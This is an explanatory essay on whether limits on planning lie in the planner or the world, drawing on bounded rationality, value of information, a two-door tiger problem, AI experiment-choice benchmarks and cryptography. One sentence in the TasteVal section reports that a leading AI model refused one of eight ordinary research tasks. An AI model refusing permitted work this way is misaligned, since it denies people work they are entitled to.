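# Cognitive and environmental limits on planning, and why the line between them is blurry

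## The two kinds of limit and why people separate them

Planning means choosing actions in advance by working out where each would probably lead. When a plan fails, or nobody manages to make one, people usually explain it in one of two ways. Either the planner overlooked something, reasoned badly or ran out of time to think, or no better plan was possible because the facts were out of reach or events were too unstable to foresee. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have debated both explanations since the 1950s, mostly under the name of bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited knowledge and computing power make choices.

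One failure can fit both explanations. The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official who must set policy on inflation and settles for a single simple goal, keeping prices level. Suppose the plan fails, and a year later prices have risen by 8% because employers across the country had already signed wage agreements that committed them to large raises. One critic points out that the agreements were on file in a few hundred local offices, and that a competent official would have thought to ask for them, added them up and foreseen the rise. Another replies that no agency compiled such figures, that collecting them would have taken most of the year, and that the official had to act in the spring. Both critics have their facts right, but they disagree about whether the lack of a total is a fact about the official or about the country.

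### Two tests

A limit on planning is cognitive if it would move when the planner reasoned better, faster or longer while the world stayed the same. It is environmental if it would remain for a better reasoner and would move only if the world, or the planner's access to it, changed. Each definition suggests a test we can run, at least in imagination. In the better-planner test, we improve the planner, hold the world fixed and look for a better result. In the changed-world test, we keep the original planner and change the world, or what the planner can see of it.

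The two kinds of limit are easy to tell apart in simple cases. A clerk who adds a column of figures wrongly would have got it right with the same figures and more care. A bettor who must call a fair coin before the toss gains nothing from another hour of thought, but would gain a great deal from seeing how the coin lands.

Many limits, though, move under both tests. A shopper faces four hundred laptops on a website, gives up after thirty and buys a poor one. After the site adds buttons that sort by price and filter by weight, the same shopper, no cleverer than before, buys a good one. Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The structure of the environment and the complexity of rational choice procedures*, study shops of this kind and show that a choice process that relies on sorting and filtering can be rationalized, meaning that an observer can describe the choices as if the shopper were following a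 consistent preference. By the definitions above, the shopper's limit was cognitive, because someone able to keep four hundred listings in mind would not need the buttons. But the cheap fix was to change the website, so knowing which kind of limit one faces does not settle where to spend money on moving it.

### Where the planner ends

Both tests also assume that someone has already drawn a line between the planner and the environment. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon warned that this line need not follow the body in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the 1955 article that did much to start the field. He wrote that what we call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the ..." For example, an animal's top running speed restricts what it can do, as a fence would, and a model of its choices has to take that speed as given. Simon also treated limits on computing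 capacity as possible constraints within which a choice takes place. He added that one may regard the state of information as a characteristic of the decision-maker just as well as of the environment, so the missing wage figures could count as either kind of limit.

The reason for the warning is that any account of rational choice has to specify which quantities the chooser controls and which stay fixed, and "environment" can simply be a name for the fixed ones. Which quantities count as environment then depends on the question. For example, an official's skill at statistics is fixed if they must decide by Friday, but it is something they can acquire if they are planning the next ten years of their career.

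Researchers have classified the same limit differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two computational theories of the mind. Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh count memory limits as part of the environment, while John Anderson and Lael Schooler count them as constraints on behavior that have themselves adapted to the structure of the environment. Neither group is wrong, because they are building different models. The encyclopedia concludes from a similar example that the right classification depends on the model and the purpose of the inquiry.

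Marcin Miłkowski, in *Models of Environment*, reads Simon as caring about the mind's inner architecture because it stays the same when the surroundings change, and so helps to explain behavior in all of them. On that reading, we could draw the line by counting whatever stays with the planner from task to task as part of the planner. This rule works well for the fence and the running speed. It works less well for a notebook, a phone or a permanent staff of analysts, since all of these may follow an official from one post to the next.

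The line blurs further when the planner lacks a fact that follows from what it already knows. In chess, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, yet neither can tell how most positions will end. Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, recalls that Simon in 1972 listed three limits on rational choice: uncertainty about consequences, incomplete knowledge of the alternatives, and calculations too complex to carry out. Simon then observed that the three "tend to merge", because what players call uncertainty in chess comes entirely from their inability to compute. The statistician Leonard Savage had raised a similar puzzle in 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π already has the answer in principle, since the definition of π implies it. In practice the bettor is as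 ignorant as if the digit were in a locked box, and may be right not to compute it if doing so would cost more than the prize.

Simon's best-known statement on the subject, written in 1990 and quoted in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, compares what shapes human rational behavior to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment and the other is the computational capabilities of the actor. He and Allen Newell had already used the scissors in 1972 to argue that nobody can predict how people solve problems by studying one blade alone. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* concludes from this that cognitive resources are adequate or inadequate only in relation to a task. An ant has very few, but whether they are enough depends on what the ant has to do. Writers often cite the scissors to support separating internal from external constraints. The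 image does distinguish the two, but it doesn't show how to attribute a particular behavior to one of them.

### What hangs on the sorting

Lindblom's essay shows why people in government care whether a limit is cognitive or environmental. He criticized a method in which an official lists every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compares every possible policy, from strict central control to the removal of all controls. He objected that the method demands intellectual capacities and sources of information that people do not have, but he did not say how much each contributed to the problem. He recommended comparing a few policies that differ only slightly from the current one, trying one, and correcting it later. This advice suits an official who lacks either capacity or information, but the distinction starts to matter when analysis becomes easier.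 Jonathan Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's critique has held up and identifies cognitive constraints as its main component. If that reading is right, better computers should weaken the case for small steps. They would change much less if missing information is the main problem, and small steps would still be useful as experiments, from which officials learn things that no analysis would have shown them.

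The distinction matters even more in arguments about whether a much smarter planner would escape the limits that people face. If the limits are mostly cognitive, such a planner should overcome them, but if they are mostly environmental, it will run into the same limits a little later. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), took the second view of many hard problems. He thought computers enlarge only "a little bit" the realm in which people can compute the best choice, and gave chess as a game in which neither people nor computers could do so. Later work on Go complicates this view. Lee describes Go as notoriously intractable for anyone who tries to calculate the best move, yet the program AlphaGo beat the best human players, without solving the game, after refining its play over millions of games between computers. Felin and Koenderink (2022), in *A Generative View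 of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, add that a clever planner may swap the task for an easier one. Someone looking for a needle in a haystack can search straw by straw, use better search rules, or fetch a strong magnet. The magnet is hard to classify as cognitive or environmental, because the searcher has to think of using one and one has to exist.

### Calculations too long to finish

Simon's 1976 paper also gives the standard example of a problem that is easy to state but soon takes too long to solve by checking every answer. A salesman has to visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest route. With *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 trips, which a computer that checks a billion per second can check in less than a thousandth of a second. Twenty cities would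 take the same computer almost two years, and twenty-five would take nearly ten million years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 cities in those two years.

A better method helps far more. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a procedure that stores the best way of covering each group of cities, so it doesn't have to be worked out again for every route. For *n* cities, the number of steps grows roughly as *n*² × 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, 25 cities take about 20 seconds. But 2ⁿ doubles with every city added, and because of this exponential growth, 60 cities would take about 130,000 years.

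Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Here, a problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but every known method needs time that grows too fast with its size. Much of the theory concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, one can check that a proposed route is shorter than 1,000 kilometers by adding up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the salesman's shortest route is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

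NP-hardness describes the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size, and the instances people meet in practice may be much easier. In 2006 a team that included William Cook found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem and proved that no shorter one exists. Simon had written that computing the best route was infeasible "for problems of any size and complexity". As far as anyone knows, that is still true of the worst case, but it is false for many useful cases. His own chess experiments of 1955 had given similar evidence. There are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play sixteen moves from the middle of a game, but Simon had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions.

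Intractability can also prevent a planner from using information it already has. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers decision-makers such as an investor who reads a firm's accounts and knows exactly how the firm's condition, the managers' choices and the audit combine to produce them. The investor has no table of how probable these accounts would be if the firm were sound, and how probable if it were not. Liu proves that, on a standard assumption about complexity, no polynomial-time method can pick the best action after every possible signal from every such process, unless one action is best whatever the firm's condition. Even if the investor would accept a roughly good action, no fast deterministic method can guarantee anything better than the investor could guarantee by ignoring the accounts, provided P ≠ NP. This holds even when only two signals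 are possible.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "every". Liu shows that simulation is enough if an investor is content to do well on average, accepts a small risk of a bad result, and faces a modest number of possible signals. The investor can run the process many times, record which conditions of the firm produced which accounts, and take the action that did best. If the number of possible signals has no such bound, then on standard assumptions about complexity, no fast method can guarantee, for every such process, a better average result than the investor would get by ignoring the accounts.

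Under the better-planner test, whether an intractable problem is a limit of the planner or of the world depends on how much better the imagined planner is, and in what respect. Simon remarked that questions of computational efficiency don't arise for an omniscient being, because it sees every consequence at once. By that standard, all intractability is cognitive. A planner whose only advantage is a faster machine still can't feasibly check every route through 25 cities, so by that standard the limit is environmental. But a planner who thinks of Held and Karp's shortcut can solve the same problem in 20 seconds, which makes the limit cognitive again.

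### Measuring what thought buys

An alternative is to measure the returns to cognition, which are how much the result improves when someone adds more or better thinking and holds everything else fixed. If *Q*(*c*) is the quality of the result that a planner reaches with an amount of thinking *c*, the return on increasing *c* to *c*′ is *Q*(*c*′) − *Q*(*c*). Returns are specific to a domain, a class of tasks with its own sources of information, resources needed to act and measure of success, and they may differ between domains. They can even be negative. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way* warns against equating limits with failure, and suggests that an unlimited memory could be disastrous because it would hold so much. The measure has its own difficulties, starting with the lack of a natural unit of thought.

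Simon describes an experiment that illustrates the measure. Subjects try to predict each symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are of one type and 30% of another. The best policy is always to guess the common symbol, but almost nobody does. People look for a pattern, end up guessing the common symbol about 70% of the time, and are right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Better reasoning would raise that to 70% but no further, because the remaining 30% is irreducible error for anyone who has seen only the earlier symbols. To remove it, a subject would need a glimpse of the next symbol. The glimpse is worth getting if its value of information, the expected gain from deciding after an observation, exceeds the effort or expense of making the observation. Thinking can therefore remove 12 percentage points of the 42% error rate, but not the other 30. This split assumes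 that subjects can't work out how the sequence was generated. If the experimenter had drawn the symbols from a computer's random-number routine, a subject who reconstructed the routine could predict all of them, and thinking would remove the other 30 points too.

Real cases seldom come with such exact figures, but we can ask the same four questions about each. Did people first class the limit as a failing of the planner or as a fact about the world? Did better reasoning, more computing, new data, or a change in the world eventually move it, or did nothing? How much did the added thinking help while everything else stayed fixed? And what remained out of reach after the best thinking anyone has applied so far?

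## Paying for information: a two-door problem and the choice of AI experiments

The official in Lindblom's example lacked a total that anyone could have added up from files in a few hundred offices. Whether this counts against the official depends on how useful the total would have been by the spring, and how much time and money it would have taken to assemble by then. The limit was cognitive if a better planner with the same staff and deadline would have sent for the files, and environmental if that planner would also have judged them too slow or expensive to collect. So we can't classify a missing fact until we know whether it would have been worth finding out.

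### What an observation is worth

In a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, showed how to calculate the value of information. It is the expected result of deciding after an observation minus the expected result of the best decision one can make now. To calculate the first quantity, one finds the best action for each thing the observation might show, then averages the expected results of those actions, weighted by how likely each observation seems beforehand.

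The value of perfect knowledge of an unknown quantity *x* is E[max *U*(*a*, *x*)] − max E[*U*(*a*, *x*)]. Here *U*(*a*, *x*) is the result of action *a* when the unknown turns out to be *x*, "max" picks the best action, and E averages over the possible values of *x*. The two terms differ only in the order of max and E, because with the information one picks the action after learning *x*, and without it one has to pick a single action for all values of *x*. So an observation that could not change the action has no value.

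Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. If the units are millions of dollars, the company's own cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of $281,250. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal the unknowns. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only about $10,400, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but the company can do far more with it, since it can bid just below the rival or stay out if the rival has bid too low. Learning both would add about $302,100, more than the sum of the separate gains, so the value of several facts together can't always be found by adding up their separate values. No real survey of the company's costs can be worth more than the clairvoyant's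 answer about them, so the company should pay at most about $10,400 for one.

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, asked how long a buyer should keep looking for a lower price. Suppose half of all sellers ask $2 and the other half $3. A buyer who calls one seller expects to pay $2.50. With two calls the expected lowest price falls to $2.25, with three to $2.125 and with four to about $2.06, so each further call saves half as much as the one before. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of another call equals its expected saving. If a buyer wants ten units and each call costs $1, the third call saves $1.25 and the fourth only 63 cents. The buyer should therefore make three calls, and expects to spend $24.25 including the calls.

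That calculation fixes the number of calls in advance. With a little more thought, a buyer who knows that the only prices are $2 and $3 can do better by stopping at the first seller who asks $2. This takes two calls on average and brings the total down to $22. The sellers, their prices and the cost of a call are unchanged, so by the better-planner test the $2.25 difference measures a cognitive limit, even though the buyer lacked only information.

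James Matheson, in a 1968 paper from Howard and Matheson's collection, went back to the bidding company and asked what it should pay for analysis. He supposed that a full study of the production process would lead the company to expect a cost of either a third or two thirds of a million dollars, with equal chances. Such a study is worth about $3,470 to the bidder, a third of what the clairvoyant could charge for revealing the exact production cost. A single random draw from a simulation of the process is worth about $1,160. If the study costs $5,000, the company should bid without it, just as Savage's bettor may be right not to work out a remote digit of π. Matheson's method treats computations and observations alike, as things worth buying only if they may change the decision enough to justify their cost.

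### A tiger behind one of two doors

A small problem from artificial intelligence lets us calculate how much of a gap thinking can close. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door without the tiger and a penalty of 100 for opening the one with it. It can also listen, with a penalty of 1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

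In the original version, the agent can't leave, and after it opens a door the tiger moves at random and the game starts again. Suppose instead that the game ends when the agent opens a door, and that the agent may leave at any point for a result of 0. The agent still aims for the best expected result, but leaving now gives it a safe alternative to continuing.

At the start each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one at random loses 45 on average. Each sound from one side multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and a sound from the other side divides them by the same number. The agent's belief therefore depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. With a lead of one, the agent is 85% sure, and opening the opposite door still loses 6.5 on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). With a lead of two, it is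 97% sure and gains 6.68 on average, and with a lead of three, it is 99.5% sure and gains 9.40.

A planner that considers only one action will leave, because leaving beats both opening a door and paying to listen. A planner that looks two actions ahead will also leave, because it can see that after one sound it would still be too unsure to open a door, so it would pay 1 and then leave anyway. A single sound therefore has zero value by Howard's definition.

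The third step changes this. Two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and when they do, opening the other door gains 6.68. The plan "listen twice, open if the sounds agree, otherwise leave" therefore has an expected result of 0.745 × 6.68 − 2, or about 2.98. Working backward from the last action gives the best result for longer plans:

| Longest plan allowed | What the best plan does | Expected result |
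|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 actions | Leaves at once | 0 |
| 3 actions | Listens twice and opens a door if the sounds agree | 2.98 |
| 4 actions | Listens up to three times and opens a door only if all the sounds agree | 3.06 |
| 5 actions | Listens up to four times and opens a door at a lead of three, or at a lead of two after the fourth sound | 4.32 |
| No limit | Listens until one side leads by three | 5.16 |

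If somebody told the agent for free where the tiger was, the expected result would be 10. Thinking can raise the result from 0 to 5.16, but no further. Of the remaining 4.84, listening fees account for 4.24, since the best plan involves listening a little over four times on average, and the small chance of meeting the tiger anyway accounts for 0.60. Recovering any of that requires a change to the listening itself, such as a lower fee or better accuracy. The best plan would yield about 7.28 if the fee were halved, or about 7.49 if the fee stayed the same and accuracy rose to 95%.

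The figures in the table apply to plans that must finish within the stated number of actions. A planner who looks only three actions ahead but replans after every sound does better than the table suggests. It listens again at a lead of zero, one or two and opens the door at a lead of three, so it follows the ideal plan without ever working out the whole of it. For such a planner, the entire return to cognition comes from looking three actions ahead instead of two, which raises its earnings from nothing to the full 5.16. Looking further ahead adds nothing more.

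The short-sighted planner is in the same position as the shopper with the four hundred laptops, because its limit also moves under the changed-world test. If listening were more than about 92% accurate, a single sound could justify opening a door, and a planner who looks two actions ahead would start to listen. At 95% accuracy, its best plan yields 3.5.

Now suppose the walls are thicker and listening is only 60% accurate. Opening a door is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 91% sure, which at this accuracy takes a lead of six. Reaching that lead takes about 25 sounds on average and so costs about 25, while the most the agent can win is 10. Every agent should therefore leave, however far ahead it plans. At 85% accuracy, any agent that planned three steps ahead could learn the missing fact, but at 60% the lack of that same fact is an environmental limit for every agent. The change comes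 at an accuracy of roughly 74%, below which no plan that involves listening has a positive expected result.

How long the agent should listen also depends on what else the world offers. In the original game, where the agent can't leave, Kaelbling and colleagues found that with 65% accuracy the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by five. With 85% accuracy, a lead of two is enough, rather than three, because the game restarts and extra listening also delays the next reward. Over many rounds, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per action, compared with about 0.98 for a lead of three.

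### Deciding what to find out

The two-door problem is a small example of a partially observable Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the chances that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and the observations that each action may produce. It has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is lost in an office building. Stopping to ask the way takes time, but if the robot drives on, it may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. When choosing an action, the robot has to weigh what it would learn against the reward it would get and where it would end up.

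This makes planning much harder, because a plan must specify what to do after every possible series of observations. With the three actions and two sounds of the original tiger game, there are 3 plans of one action, 27 of two, 2,187 of three, about 14 million of four and more than 600 trillion of five. The tiger game is still easy to solve, because all histories with the same lead call for the same action, so the agent only has to keep count. Most problems have no such shortcut. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan of limited length under partial observation is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially, with no limit on time. It includes everything in NP, and most researchers think it includes much more. A fast method for this kind of planning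 would therefore solve every NP problem quickly. For plans of unlimited length, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan reaches a given expected result.

These results describe the worst case, and planners have ways around them. One shortcut is to evaluate each possible observation on its own and make the best one if it is worth making. This is quick and often works, but it fails completely in the two-door problem because the first sound is valuable only as part of a series. A planner that used the shortcut would leave, and might well say afterwards that it lacked information.

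Stigler noticed that a buyer who enters a wholly new market doesn't know how widely prices vary, and so can't tell how many sellers to call. The two-door calculation avoided a similar problem by assuming the agent knew that listening was 85% accurate. An agent that didn't know this would first have to find out how accurate its hearing was, and decide how much to spend on finding out. Stigler left the problem for others to explore. In practice, people start from a rough guess based on similar markets and revise it as quotes come in.

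### Choosing experiments in AI research

Much of the information in AI research takes processor time to obtain. Testing an idea about training a model usually requires training one, which may occupy an expensive chip for hours or days. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models and human experts choose such experiments and learn from the results. They call this skill experimental research taste, and they wanted to measure it separately from programming skill.

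Two agents split the work. The Researcher, which was the one being tested, described an experiment in words. The Coder wrote the program, ran it on a single Nvidia H100 processor and reported the result without interpreting it or suggesting what to try next. The Researcher then read the report and designed another experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 was the Coder in every run, whether the Researcher was a person or a machine. Each run ended after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. The Researcher could see how its attempts scored on one set of data, but its final score came from another set that it never saw.

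The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no later model can train on the answers, but they publish a similar task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens, or fragments of words, from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts clean text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu. A Researcher could use processor hours to find out how many times to repeat the Zulu pages, or could guess and use the hours for something else.

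For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt on each task as the human baseline.

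Efficiency here means how little processor time a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert's run ends at some score after 40 hours and a model passes that score after 20, the model is twice as efficient. If the model's final score is lower, the comparison uses the time the expert took to pass that score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure covers seven tasks, because the model refused to do the eighth. The interval is wide mainly because results vary so much between tasks.

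Although Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient, it finished at only 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's scores 1. The gap arises because progress slows toward the end of a run. A slightly better Researcher can pass the expert's final score with much of the budget unused, and then gain only a little from the rest. From December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every three months, while their final scores doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear sign of speeding up. The benefit of better thinking in this domain therefore depends on whether it is measured by the final result or by how much of the budget is needed to reach the same result.

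Opus 5.5 and the experts differ in knowledge as well as reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of added thought. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to isolating it by running a single model, Claude Opus 5.0, with different amounts of reasoning. Its efficiency was 0.58 times the experts' at the low setting, 0.97 times at the medium one and 1.29 times at the highest. They then built a version that could not sit idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary highest setting and cost 53% more, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no gain. It searched the literature more widely, and it often wrote down in advance what result it expected and what would make it stop an experiment early. Since the processor, the Coder and the tasks stayed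 the same, any gain in these runs came from thinking.

Some of the gain probably comes from skipping experiments whose results one can foresee. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. They measured the average error relative to how much scores had typically moved between experiments in that run. Guessing that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.61. To estimate the unavoidable error, the team repeated 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random settings, and got 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between these two figures. So with better reasoning, the Researcher could have inferred part of what an experiment reveals from what it already knew, without using the processor. The unavoidable error for anyone who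 has only the description is probably somewhat higher than 0.21, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might carry out the same instructions.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the same models in a changed environment, withholding the scoring formula and the practice scores for four tasks. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own practice tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The better planner thus found a better substitute for the missing information, so how much the loss counted as environmental depended on the planner.

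The experts were still better at accounting for chance. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores vary by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The agent in the two-door problem knows from the start how accurate its listening is, whereas these experts used an experiment to find out how reliable their scores were.

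### What the efficiency figure leaves out

The processor budget doesn't include the Researcher's own thinking, so a model could think as much as the time limit allowed. This suits a laboratory where chips are the scarce resource, but it means 2.3 doesn't measure total cost. Counting all costs would make the model look better, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

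A more important omission is the choice of what to work on, since the tasks come with the problem already stated and usually with a clear score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, published in August 2026, partly tests this choice. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model has to say which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The experts may be wrong about which project would turn out better, but these results give no sign that models choose problems as well as they choose experiments.

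TasteVal also provides little evidence about new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either. Both groups did well within 40 hours on one chip by combining and adjusting known methods. It is unknown whether better choices would save as much processor time on a problem that needed an invention.

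### Experiments that take a fixed time

One objection to treating missing information as a failure of thought is that some experiments can't be shortened, however well they are chosen. A laboratory that wants to know how a large model behaves after three months of training may have to train it for three months.

The objection is correct about any single experiment, but a project usually contains many. Suppose a laboratory needs ten one-month exploratory experiments, run one after another, and then a six-month final test, for a total of 16 months. If a better planner gets the same knowledge from the exploratory stage 2.3 times as fast, that stage shrinks to a little over four months and the project to a little over ten. The whole project then goes only about 1.5 times as fast, and even a planner who needed no exploratory experiments would have to wait six months for the final test. Better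 choices of experiments therefore save a smaller share of the total time when the final test takes up more of it.

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) quotes a forecast called AI 2027 that draws the opposite conclusion from the slowness of experiments. The forecast predicts that without better choice of experiments, AI research would meet "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". On this view, choosing well matters so much because each wasted experiment loses months. Both arguments are sound where they apply, since choice matters most when experiments are slow and there are many to choose from, and stops mattering once a single unavoidable one remains.

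Planners can also shorten some experiments whose length looks fixed, by trying the idea on a small model first, running several versions side by side, or stopping when the early results are bad enough. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary version. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that running experiments side by side helps less than it seems to, because more chips allow more experiments per round but not more rounds of learning from the results. Their own figure concerns rounds, since each Researcher had one chip and ran one experiment at a time.

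TasteVal does not measure how much of real research consists of waiting. Its tasks were chosen so that a person could make good progress in 40 hours of processor time, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. In a field where the decisive test takes years, the same skill at choosing experiments would save a smaller share of the time. When the information does not exist yet, as with future events in a child's life, there is no experiment to choose.

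## Secret keys implied by public data: the attack on the HAWK signature scheme

The number 8051 determines its two prime factors, so they can be found by calculation, without an experiment. The mathematician Carl Pomerance, who later invented one of the fastest factoring methods, was given this problem in a school contest in about 1960, with five minutes to solve it. He could have divided by each prime in turn and found the answer at the 23rd prime, 83. But he suspected there was a shortcut, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and ran out of time. The shortcut is that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

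Pomerance had all the information he needed by the standards of information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify an outcome. Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8051, so the entropy of the factors is zero for anyone who knows the product. The same is true of the 617-digit products common in RSA, a widely used system for encryption and signatures. The owner of an RSA key can publish the product but keeps the two primes secret. Gongora explains in *Digital security* that multiplying two large primes is far easier than recovering them from the product, and RSA depends on this difference.

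### What looks random depends on the observer

Shannon's measure leaves out the work needed to use information, but cryptographers include it when they define a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. The string passes as random if no polynomial-time test can tell it from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

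The seed determines every bit of the string, so an observer with enough computing power can try seeds until one reproduces it. A 40-bit seed has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tests a billion per second can try them all in 18 minutes. With an 80-bit seed, the same computer would need 38 million years.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turn this dependence on the observer into a measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider a bounded observer, one with a fixed budget of computation, who wants to describe some data *X* as briefly as possible. The observer may use any program *P* that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit *T*. The best program, *P*\*, minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The time-bounded entropy of the data is H_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)],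 which is the part that still looks random to this observer.

Suppose a good generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is 256 bits, because only the seed is random. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string, here about a million bits. They also show that *P*\* is very short, so the observer finds almost no structure to learn. (Chaotic systems such as the weather are different, because their long-run averages can be learnable even when their exact state isn't predictable.) If the observer has enough time to search all the seeds, most of the apparent randomness in the same string disappears.

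All this assumes that such generators exist, which researchers conjecture but have not proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

### A cipher that thinking cannot break

Some secrets do not depend on any such conjecture. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. To send the number 8051 with the pad 3772, the sender adds each pair of digits and ignores the carries, which gives 1723. The receiver subtracts the pad the same way and recovers 8051.

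An eavesdropper who sees 1723 can try all 10,000 possible pads, but this produces each of the 10,000 possible messages exactly once. Shannon proved that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. The return to cognition is therefore zero, however clever the eavesdropper is and however much computing power they have, and the limit is environmental in the strictest sense. That changes only if the eavesdropper sees the pad or the users make a mistake.

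In the 1940s, Soviet agencies used some one-time pads twice, which let codebreakers work out text that no amount of thinking could have recovered if each pad had been used only once. If two messages are encrypted with the same pad, subtracting one from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the original messages. American codebreakers in the Venona project used this to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

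One-time pads are rarely practical, because users must share in advance as much secret key as they will ever send in messages. Most systems instead stretch a short key, perhaps 256 bits, and use the result like a pad. Usually only one key will then decrypt a message of ordinary length into readable text, so an observer who can search through the possible keys can read the message. The limit therefore holds only for observers who can't do that search, whereas with a true pad it holds for everyone without the key.

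### What HAWK relied on

HAWK is a digital signature scheme in which a user signs documents with a secret key and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. The public key contains enough information to forge signatures, so the scheme is secure only if nobody can extract that information. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. HAWK's designers submitted it in response.

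HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points. On graph paper, repeatedly adding and subtracting the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reach every crossing point. The arrows (5, 3) and (3, 2) can also reach every point, though less conveniently. Suppose someone publishes only the squared lengths of the longer pair, 34 and 13, and a third number, 21, that fixes the angle between them. The secret is how to combine the longer arrows to get the arrows of length 1.

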